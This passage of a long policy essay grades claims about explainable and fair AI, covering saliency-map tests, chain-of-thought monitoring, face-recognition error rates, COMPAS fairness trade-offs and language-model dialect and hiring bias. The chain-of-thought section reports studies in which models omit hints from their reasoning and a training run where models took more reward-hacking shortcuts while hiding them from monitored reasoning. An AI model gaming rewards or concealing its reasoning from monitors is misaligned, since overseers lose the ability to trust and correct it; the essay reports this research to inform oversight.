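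DARPA tested explanations on users, which many researchers in the field had not done. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and three colleagues reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The teams also found cases in which training a model to explain itself made it more accurate, which is further evidence against a fixed trade-off. These user studies can't establish whether an explanation is true, because people may like a false explanation and may even perform better with it if the program's answers are good.

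Rudin distrusted explanations that come from a second, simpler model. She reasoned that if the simpler model agreed with the original in every case, it could replace the original. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it describes the original wrongly in the other 10%, and a user facing one decision can't tell whether it falls in that 10%.

For images, the usual added explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Many maps use the same slopes as training does, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrated the idea with a model that has only two inputs:

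f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The slopes are w₁ and w₂. If the weights are 3 and −1, the map shows that the first input has the larger effect and that the second acts in the opposite direction. Changing the weights should change the map.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had nothing sensible to learn. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely depended on the weights or the training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network, and the resulting map looks much like a drawing of the edges in the picture.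 A map of a bird's edges looks like a good reason for answering "bird" whether or not the network has learned anything about birds.

Later studies made it less clear which methods fail the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on composite pictures, in which one model had to name a shape and another a digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, since its maps highlighted the object each model needed and differed from those of a random network. The original result therefore depended partly on the choice of pictures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the slopes unaltered do respond to random weights, but suggested that this may be partly because random networks produce noisier slopes. So a method can fail the test because the pictures are too simple, or pass it because of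 noise, and researchers have no set of correct maps to check the results against.

A more direct approach, occlusion mapping, covers one part of an image at a time and records how the output changes. Loehr (2018), in a comment on the Strategic Plan's update in *AI RFI Responses*, proposed it as a way to expose a faulty tank detector. If covering the sky changes the answer and covering the tank does not, something is wrong with the detector. Every value in the map comes from running the network, so the map can't be independent of it. But the map shows only which parts of the image mattered, and the user still has to guess why.

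NIST staff later wrote four principles for explainable AI, in which they made giving an explanation and giving an accurate one separate requirements. The Strategic Plan had not made this distinction. Researchers now usually call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the output.

### Reasons in writing

Since 2024, AI companies have trained language models to write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text often reads like the coherent story that Winston and Sussman asked for, although they thought this kind of statistical program couldn't produce one.

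A model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to be a true account of how it reached its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats this reasoning as an intermediate product that the model learns to make because it helps to produce a good output. This training favours text that helps the model reach the answer, but it doesn't require the text to mention everything that affected the answer. Some of the reasoning can also happen inside the network without being written down.

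Researchers can check for omissions in a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, although researchers have to allow for answers that change by chance. They then look at whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it for 10 of them, the model was faithful in 10 of those 40 cases, or 25%.

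*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. Some prompts suggested an answer, and others contained worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The bias reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, but the models almost never mentioned it in their explanations and gave other reasons for the biased answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length. These did better but still usually failed to mention the hints they had used. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

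These conditions are unfavourable for written reasoning, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without any working, whereas a long task may force it to write down intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that reading the reasoning for signs of bad intentions was therefore worthwhile, though imperfect, and that developers could easily lose the opportunity to do so. The prominent deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

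This changes what the reasoning has to do. A supervisor who wants to catch misbehaviour can make do with an incomplete account if it contains enough clues. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) measured this by giving the reasoning to a second model, the monitor, and scoring it as

share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes six of the tests used to score monitors, which don't see the model's final answer. In some, the monitor looks for the effect of a planted hint or of an instruction to answer wrongly on purpose. In another, it has to predict whether the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked the necessary information. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores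 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI's summary of this work, concluded that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence even when it would be a poor explanation to give a patient or a defendant. When Anthropic's researchers investigate a misbehaving model, they read its reasoning cautiously, then change the situation and check whether its behaviour changes as they would expect from its stated reasons.

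### What happens when training punishes the explanation

In October 2026 Google published figures showing how training can spoil this evidence. A model in training is rewarded for completing tasks and sometimes finds a shortcut, such as passing the automatic check without doing the work. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning.

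Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.4 on average because it succeeds 40% of the time, and the grader deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut then earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. The deduction is meant to discourage shortcuts, but a system scores highest by taking them without mentioning them.

Something like this happened in Google's run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

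| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair guide to how many the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave them unmentioned.

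The result is a problem for Winston and Sussman's proposal that developers correct a bad agent until no similar explanation could justify a similar action. In Google's run, the explanations became rarer while the actions became more common, so a supervisor who checked only the explanations would have thought the correction was working.

Penalties with other purposes may also make a model's written reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an earlier experiment on openly available models, with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its behaviour before training. The models still learned to cheat, but in their reasoning they now appeared to be solving the problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a badly chosen reward as another possible cause. Brodsky (2026) reported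 in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that innocent-looking reasoning is particularly dangerous when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

Training can also improve written reasoning, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* provides the best evidence of this. It describes a method that encourages the reasoning to retain as much information as possible about the output. In some models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, the method restored much of what was lost. On three tests, it also helped monitors predict the behaviour of undegraded models.

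### Will the reasoning stay readable?

More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, using two indirect measures. They tested how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like when asked, since a model that can do this might also be able to keep clues out of its reasoning.

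The first measure improved as models got better at predicting text. Developers express this as perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Some changes to network design also improved unwritten reasoning. The second measure could rise when developers trained models with rewards or on text from other models. Wang and colleagues called both measures imperfect, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

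The outlook had been better eight months earlier, in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that leading models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that this control declined with further training and longer thinking. At least one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was already an exception. Cheng noted that it had very strong control, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. How much this matters is uncertain, because *The First Few Tokens Matter*, which compared 12 models, found that the link between control and monitorability varied with the task and the test.

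The link with perplexity is more troubling, because lowering perplexity is a large part of how companies improve models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered evidence that the link is consistent and asked every leading company to publish its own figures, as OpenAI had. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes regular reporting on five conditions that monitoring depends on, so that outsiders could see which one failed first.

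### Grades

The Strategic Plan asked for systems that explain "the reasons for their results". A plausible account that omits the real reason doesn't meet that standard. Small models for tabular data can meet it in full. Large language models readily produce explanations, but users cannot reliably tell which ones give the real reasons. Winston and Sussman were right to insist that people be able to challenge an agent's story, though doing so has to include experiments on the agent as well as questions about the story.

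| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Techniques with built-in explanations are "generally less accurate" (Strategic Plan) | Partly held |
| Few mechanisms exist for explaining the results of deep learning (Strategic Plan) | Held, then overtaken |
| Researchers must, and by implication can, build accurate systems that explain their own results (Strategic Plan) | Partly held |
| Deep learning offers "no coherent stories" (Winston and Sussman) | Held, then overtaken |
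| A coherent story that people can challenge should be a condition of deployment (Winston and Sussman) | Partly held |

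## Did more representative data make face recognition fairer?

Making AI explain its decisions was a research problem with no obvious solution. But governments heard about a simpler remedy for AI that worked worse for some groups of people than for others: training it on better data.

When the National Science and Technology Council discussed criminal justice in the White House report, it wrote that "AI needs good data" and that incomplete or biased data can make bias worse. It didn't promise that good data would eliminate bias. JASON, however, expected extra training data to prevent serious mistakes that developers could foresee.

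Some public commenters went further. In a comment published by the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2016, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote that biased results often come from a lack of good data, and asked governments to "help rectify this" by releasing robust datasets. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, blamed both bad data and badly designed algorithms.

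By the 2018 call for comments, face recognition had become the standard example of AI bias. IBM's *Response to RFI on National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2018) pointed to commercial systems that worked less well for some ages, genders and races. IBM wrote that a model will be biased if its training data are, and that more diversity in the data "translates to more diverse AI systems and outcomes". It also asked for research on how to define fairness and detect bias, so data was not its only remedy.

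The Center for Data Innovation (2018) wrote that developers' training data "overwhelmingly consists of white, male faces" and that many systems therefore did worse on women and minorities. It welcomed a large public dataset of faces that IBM had just announced, but called it "insufficient to solve the problem" and warned against relying on one company. It wanted federal agencies to build more public datasets of faces "that reflect the diversity of the United States", as "an unbiased resource" for developers. Its parent organisation, ITIF, repeated the request that December in *Develop Shared Pools of High-Quality, App-Specific Training and Validation Data* (2018), which proposed that NIST build the datasets with police and civil society groups.

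IBM and the Center both stopped short of promising that better data would eliminate bias, but NSCAI, a federal commission on AI and national security, dropped their hedges when it summarised the comments. It reduced the Center's advice to "Public datasets could remedy bias" and put "Eliminate data bias" near the top of its list of main themes.

### Representative data and balanced data

A dataset is representative of the United States if each group's share of the data matches its share of the population. A representative sample of 100,000 Americans would include only about 1,000 Native Americans.

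The White House report had already explained why representative data might not be enough, using an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in which a program learns to tell real names from fake ones. Fake names are often fanciful, so the program learns to treat any first name that appears only once in the data as probably fake. A small ethnic group with its own first names will have more names that appear only once, so the program wrongly rejects more of its members. This happens because the group is small, even though the data represent the population correctly. In a footnote, the council added that models usually get more accurate with more examples, which can also favour the majority.

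Training adds to the problem because it lowers a network's average error, and a tiny improvement for the majority can lower that average more than a large improvement for a minority. Suppose a network makes errors on 2% of the majority and on 10% of a group that makes up 1% of the sample. Halving the small group's error rate would lower the overall rate by 0.05 percentage points (0.01 × 5), while cutting the majority's rate from 2% to 1.9% would lower it by about 0.1 points (0.99 × 0.1). A balanced dataset, with equal numbers from each group, would remove this effect, but the Center had not asked for one.

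### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The White House report recommended specialised tests to protect against unintended results. Its example was a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although earlier testing had shown high accuracy overall.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and by skin tone on a scale from dermatology. In two existing collections of test faces, about 80% and 86% of the faces were lighter-skinned, so a program could do well on them while often failing on darker faces.

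Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original study had not named.

| Company | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
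| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the original study improved greatly in little more than a year, while the two added in the follow-up had error rates close to those the first three had started with, so public criticism had apparently worked. The follow-up is weaker evidence about the effect of training data, because the companies could change several things at once. Microsoft announced that it had expanded its training data, with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and had also improved the classifier. The three companies also knew which test they had failed, and Raji and Buolamwini reused the same photographs.

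Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising them. The Center for Data Innovation had supported its claim about face recognition with a *New York Times* article on *Gender Shades*, but *Gender Shades* did not test recognition.

IBM released its promised dataset of about a million faces in January 2019. That March, NBC News reported that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and that the people in them had not agreed to this use. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Its experience showed that the remedy has a drawback its comment had not mentioned, because someone has to collect the extra faces from the missing groups.

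### False matches and missed matches

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. It can make two kinds of error:

- A false match (or false positive) occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold.
- A false non-match (or false negative) occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it.

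Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The consequences of each error depend on how the system is used. When a phone checks its owner's face, a false non-match inconveniences the owner, but a false match lets in a stranger. When police search photographs for a suspect, a false match can point them to an innocent person. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a picture from a shop's camera.

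In December 2019 NIST published a study of face recognition itself, much larger than *Gender Shades*. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from visa applications, border crossings and police files. Most performed differently for different demographic groups. Where the records didn't give ethnicity, NIST used country of birth instead, which is a rough guide in countries with mixed populations.

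The differences between groups were mainly in false matches. NIST found that false match rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. Many algorithms produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and in American police photographs Native Americans had the highest rates. Women also had higher rates than men. In searches of a large gallery, African American women had particularly high rates, although a few of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups.

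The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies that sell these systems, objected that large ratios can describe very small risks. It pointed out that only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the police photographs. This is a fair point about comparing two photographs, as in a passport check, but a rate just under 1% would be far too high for a search, which compares one face with every face in the gallery.

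### What a fixed threshold does in a large search

More recent figures from NIST show how much false match rates can differ between two groups. Verihubs, an identity verification company, quotes an example from the institute's 2022 report on demographic differences. At a threshold that gave Polish men aged 35 to 50 a false match rate of 1 in 25,000, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about 1 in 35, roughly 700 times as high. The example combines differences in sex, age and region, so it doesn't measure the effect of race alone.

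Suppose police search a gallery of one million people for someone who isn't in it, and 100,000 of the people in the gallery are of the same sex, age group and region as that person. These are the comparisons that the rates describe, and false matches with the other 900,000 are much less likely, so the calculation leaves them out. The expected number of false alarms is

people of the same group in the gallery × false match rate

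For the Polish man this is 100,000 ÷ 25,000 = 4. For the Nigerian woman it is 100,000 ÷ 35, or about 2,860.

No police force could use a search that returned thousands of wrong names, so police would raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold makes false matches a thousand times rarer for both groups. The expected number of false matches per search falls to 0.004 for the man and 2.86 for the woman. If false matches occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰⁰⁴, or 0.4%, for the man and 1 − e⁻²·⁸⁶, or 94%, for the woman. Almost every search for a member of her group would still produce a false lead.

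In practice the ratio between groups can change with the threshold, and some search programs adjust their scores to the gallery. But the example explains why the Security Industry Association and its critics could both cite NIST's study. Error rates that are low for every group in a single comparison can still produce very unequal results in a search.

### How much was due to the data?

NIST's tests can't show directly whether more representative data made face recognition fairer, because developers submit finished programs and don't have to reveal their training data. The best clue in the 2019 study was that some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the large gap in false matches between Asian and white faces that was common in algorithms developed elsewhere. Patrick Grother, who led the study, called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce fairer results,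 but stressed that the study had not examined causes. A developer's location only suggests what is in its training data, although it is hard to think of a better explanation for the pattern than differences in that data.

*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), by Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues, reports a better-controlled experiment that kept the network the same and changed only the mixture of faces it was trained on. Training on African faces alone produced less bias than training on a balanced set, and mixtures with extra African faces also gave fairer results. The composition of the data therefore affects fairness, but a representative or balanced dataset isn't necessarily the fairest.

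Better cameras can account for only part of any improvement. They help with false non-matches, because an underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person loses detail needed for matching. But false matches come mainly from similarities between people's faces and occur even in photographs of perfect quality, according to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's report on its continuing tests (results table updated March 2025). Training data could still be a cause, because how similar two faces appear to a network depends on which features it has learned to distinguish. A network trained on few photographs of elderly Nigerian women may not have learned the features that set them apart.

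Better models have certainly helped. In a presentation on NIST's tests, Grother illustrated "broad durable gains" with the results of one American developer, Rank One Computing, from 2017 to 2026. The results showed how often its algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person when the threshold allowed one false match in a million comparisons. With a more accurate algorithm, an operator can reduce false matches for everyone by setting a stricter threshold, and lose fewer correct matches than before. The public benefits only if operators replace their old software, and Grother listed the continued use of outdated algorithms as a risk.

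More diverse data has therefore probably made face recognition fairer, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it explains, because developers changed their data and their models together. The gap in false matches has also persisted even though companies knew about it and had good reason to close it. Face recognition should have been easy to fix with more data, because each comparison has a correct answer and the missing data are easy to identify. Bias in what a system is trained to predict, or in how fairness is defined, is harder to fix this way.

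| Claim | Grade for face recognition |
|---|---|
| Incomplete or biased data can make bias worse (White House report) | Held |
| Extra training data prevents serious mistakes that developers can foresee (JASON) | Partly held |
| More diverse data leads to more diverse systems and outcomes (IBM) | Partly held |
| Public datasets that reflect the population can reduce bias and serve as "an unbiased resource" (Center for Data Innovation) | Partly held |

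## Which biases does better data leave in place?

The White House report qualified its own call for good data with Moritz Hardt's example of the false-name detector. Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the program treats any first name that occurs only once in its data as fake. The data cover 100,000 real people, 99,000 from the majority and 1,000 from the minority, which matches the population exactly. Each group has 1,000 first names of its own, all equally common. A member of the majority then shares a name with about 99 other people, so the program almost never rejects it. For a member of the minority, the chance that none of the other 999 members has the same name is

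(1 − 1/1,000)⁹⁹⁹ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

The program would reject more than a third of the minority, although it has no information about ethnicity.

More data would solve this problem, even in the same proportions. With a sample ten times as large, the chance falls to about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%. But some biases don't shrink as the data grow. The National Science and Technology Council also warned that a program trained on biased hiring decisions could perpetuate the bias. More of the same decisions would only teach the program that bias more precisely.

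The council also wrote that developers with the best intentions can produce biased systems by accident, and it rejected the "common misconception" that an algorithm is biased if and only if its developers are.

### When a program predicts the wrong thing

A program trained on past hiring decisions predicts whom the company would have hired, but the company wants to know who would do the job well. Developers often make this kind of substitution because the outcome they care about is hard to measure and a similar one is already recorded.

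*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from American healthcare. Many health systems use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help from nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used program gave to patients of a large hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' medical records and costs. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white.

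The program used a year of insurance claims and left out race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra help, and doctors considered whether others above the 55th should get it too. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients generally had to be sicker to get the same score.

The cause was the label, the outcome the program had learned to predict, which was the next year's medical costs. The program predicted these about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and a lack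 of trust between Black patients and the health system. Even a program that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect with a simulation that replaced the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on how ill patients actually were that year, which isn't available in advance, so a better program would probably produce a smaller increase.

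Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new programs on the same patients, changing only the label:

| Label | Black share of the highest-scoring 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

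Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group but made the program worse at finding the most expensive patients.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it changed the label to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Human review had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who entered the hospital's programme, 19.2% were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

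### When definitions of fairness conflict

Just after writing that AI needs good data, the council gave the example of "apparently biased" programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It was referring to an investigation of one such program, COMPAS, by the news organisation ProPublica, which explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked criminal records to see who reoffended within two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

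| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disagreed about whether it was biased, though both had accurate figures. ProPublica considered it biased because its mistakes tended to harm Black defendants and benefit white ones. Northpointe answered that a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row of the table shows.

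Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sides could not both get what they wanted. The argument uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people labelled high risk among those who do not reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people labelled low risk among those who do reoffend.
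- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people who reoffend among those labelled high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. These correct alarms make up a share PPV of all alarms, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct one. Dividing the number of false alarms by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

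FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct alarms | 350 | 210 |
| False alarms | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
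| False positive rate | 30% | About 13% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive one in the first group as in the second.

A month before the White House report came out, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. The result concerns three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that 60% of the people in each group with a score of 0.6 reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not.

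The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

p = px + (1 − p)y

This rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y. If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only if y = 0 and x = 1, meaning the program predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly.

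This result holds however large the sample is, because Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the program already knew the exact reoffending rate for every combination of recorded characteristics. New kinds of information about each person could bring the predictions closer to perfect, but COMPAS put about a third of the defendants in ProPublica's data in the wrong category. The result also applies to human judges who estimate risk.

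*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that a processing error in the data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so better data left ProPublica's main complaint intact.

A deeper problem is that the data record contact with the police and courts, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the base rates are misleading, and so are the comparisons that depend on them. The healthcare program used costs as a measure of illness, and COMPAS may have the same fault because it uses arrests as a measure of crime.

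### Bias that language models learn from text

Language models train on text, much of it from the web, and pick up associations that nobody chose to teach them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of five models for prejudice against speakers of African American English. Their materials included 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a standard American English version with the same meaning. They put each tweet into a sentence that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

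The models associated the dialect with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court works like this, so the figures show an association in the models but can't measure how much harm it does in practice.

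When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the models gave only positive descriptions. Companies had trained these models on people's ratings of their answers. This training had made the open stereotypes more favourable but had no clear effect on the hidden ones, which tests that mentioned race would have missed.

Missing data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic filters for quality and offensive language remove it more often. But Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed the dialect better and also showed more prejudice against its speakers. Training models on more of the dialect might therefore improve how well they process it without making them fairer.

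Dialect prejudice persists in newer models. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models on judgements related to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin did worst overall. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias was stronger when a model was given both tweets together, as it might be when ranking job applicants.

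Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias with data, by training a model on pairs of tweets with identical scores so that it would learn to ignore the dialect. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement often disappeared when it compared two.

### Hiring and lending

Tests that change an applicant's name give a very different picture. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted an experiment in which researchers had sent fictitious applications to large American companies. They gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and asked whether to call each applicant. Only the pairs with different answers reveal a bias. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap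 of

(953 − 443)/24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The original experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers. Of the 13 models released since 2024, four had no significant gap between white and Black names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues think later stages of training, in which companies shape a model's behaviour, probably explain the change. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models had been trained.

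*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on applications with names associated with different races, ethnicities and Indian castes, and found little or no bias. Such results may depend on how simple the test is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) took tests in which models had shown little bias and added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

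The direction of bias can also vary with the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes scoring in favour of women as widespread, but suggests that the wording of the task and the job description may affect which sex a model scores higher. Some apparent bias may not be specific to race or sex. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that programs that search for suitable applicants could be about as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographic groups as to demographic ones.

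Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias without new training data, using a method from interpretability research. They recorded a model's internal activity on texts about members of two groups, such as men and women, and calculated the average difference between the activity for each group, which defines a direction. If men average 3 along this direction and women average 1, the method sets every candidate to 2, so the model can no longer use that signal. Afterward, bias was usually below 1 percentage point and never above 2.5, and most models lost little general ability.

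Mortgage decisions can show the older pattern of discrimination. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received each application twice, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the prompt did not state their race.

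Three of the models rejected significantly more applications from the minority neighbourhoods. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions, but still tended to give more reasons for rejecting the minority version when it rejected both. Instructions to avoid bias did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents, so a lender might be able to remove much of this bias by leaving that figure out.

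Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in this study and the largest gap in favour of Black names in the study by Gao and colleagues. Kondapally and colleagues found that it rated African American English unfavourably. A model can therefore favour Black applicants in one test and disadvantage them in another without any change in its training data. A government could not use a single bias score to judge whether its data were good enough.

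### Is a new label better data?

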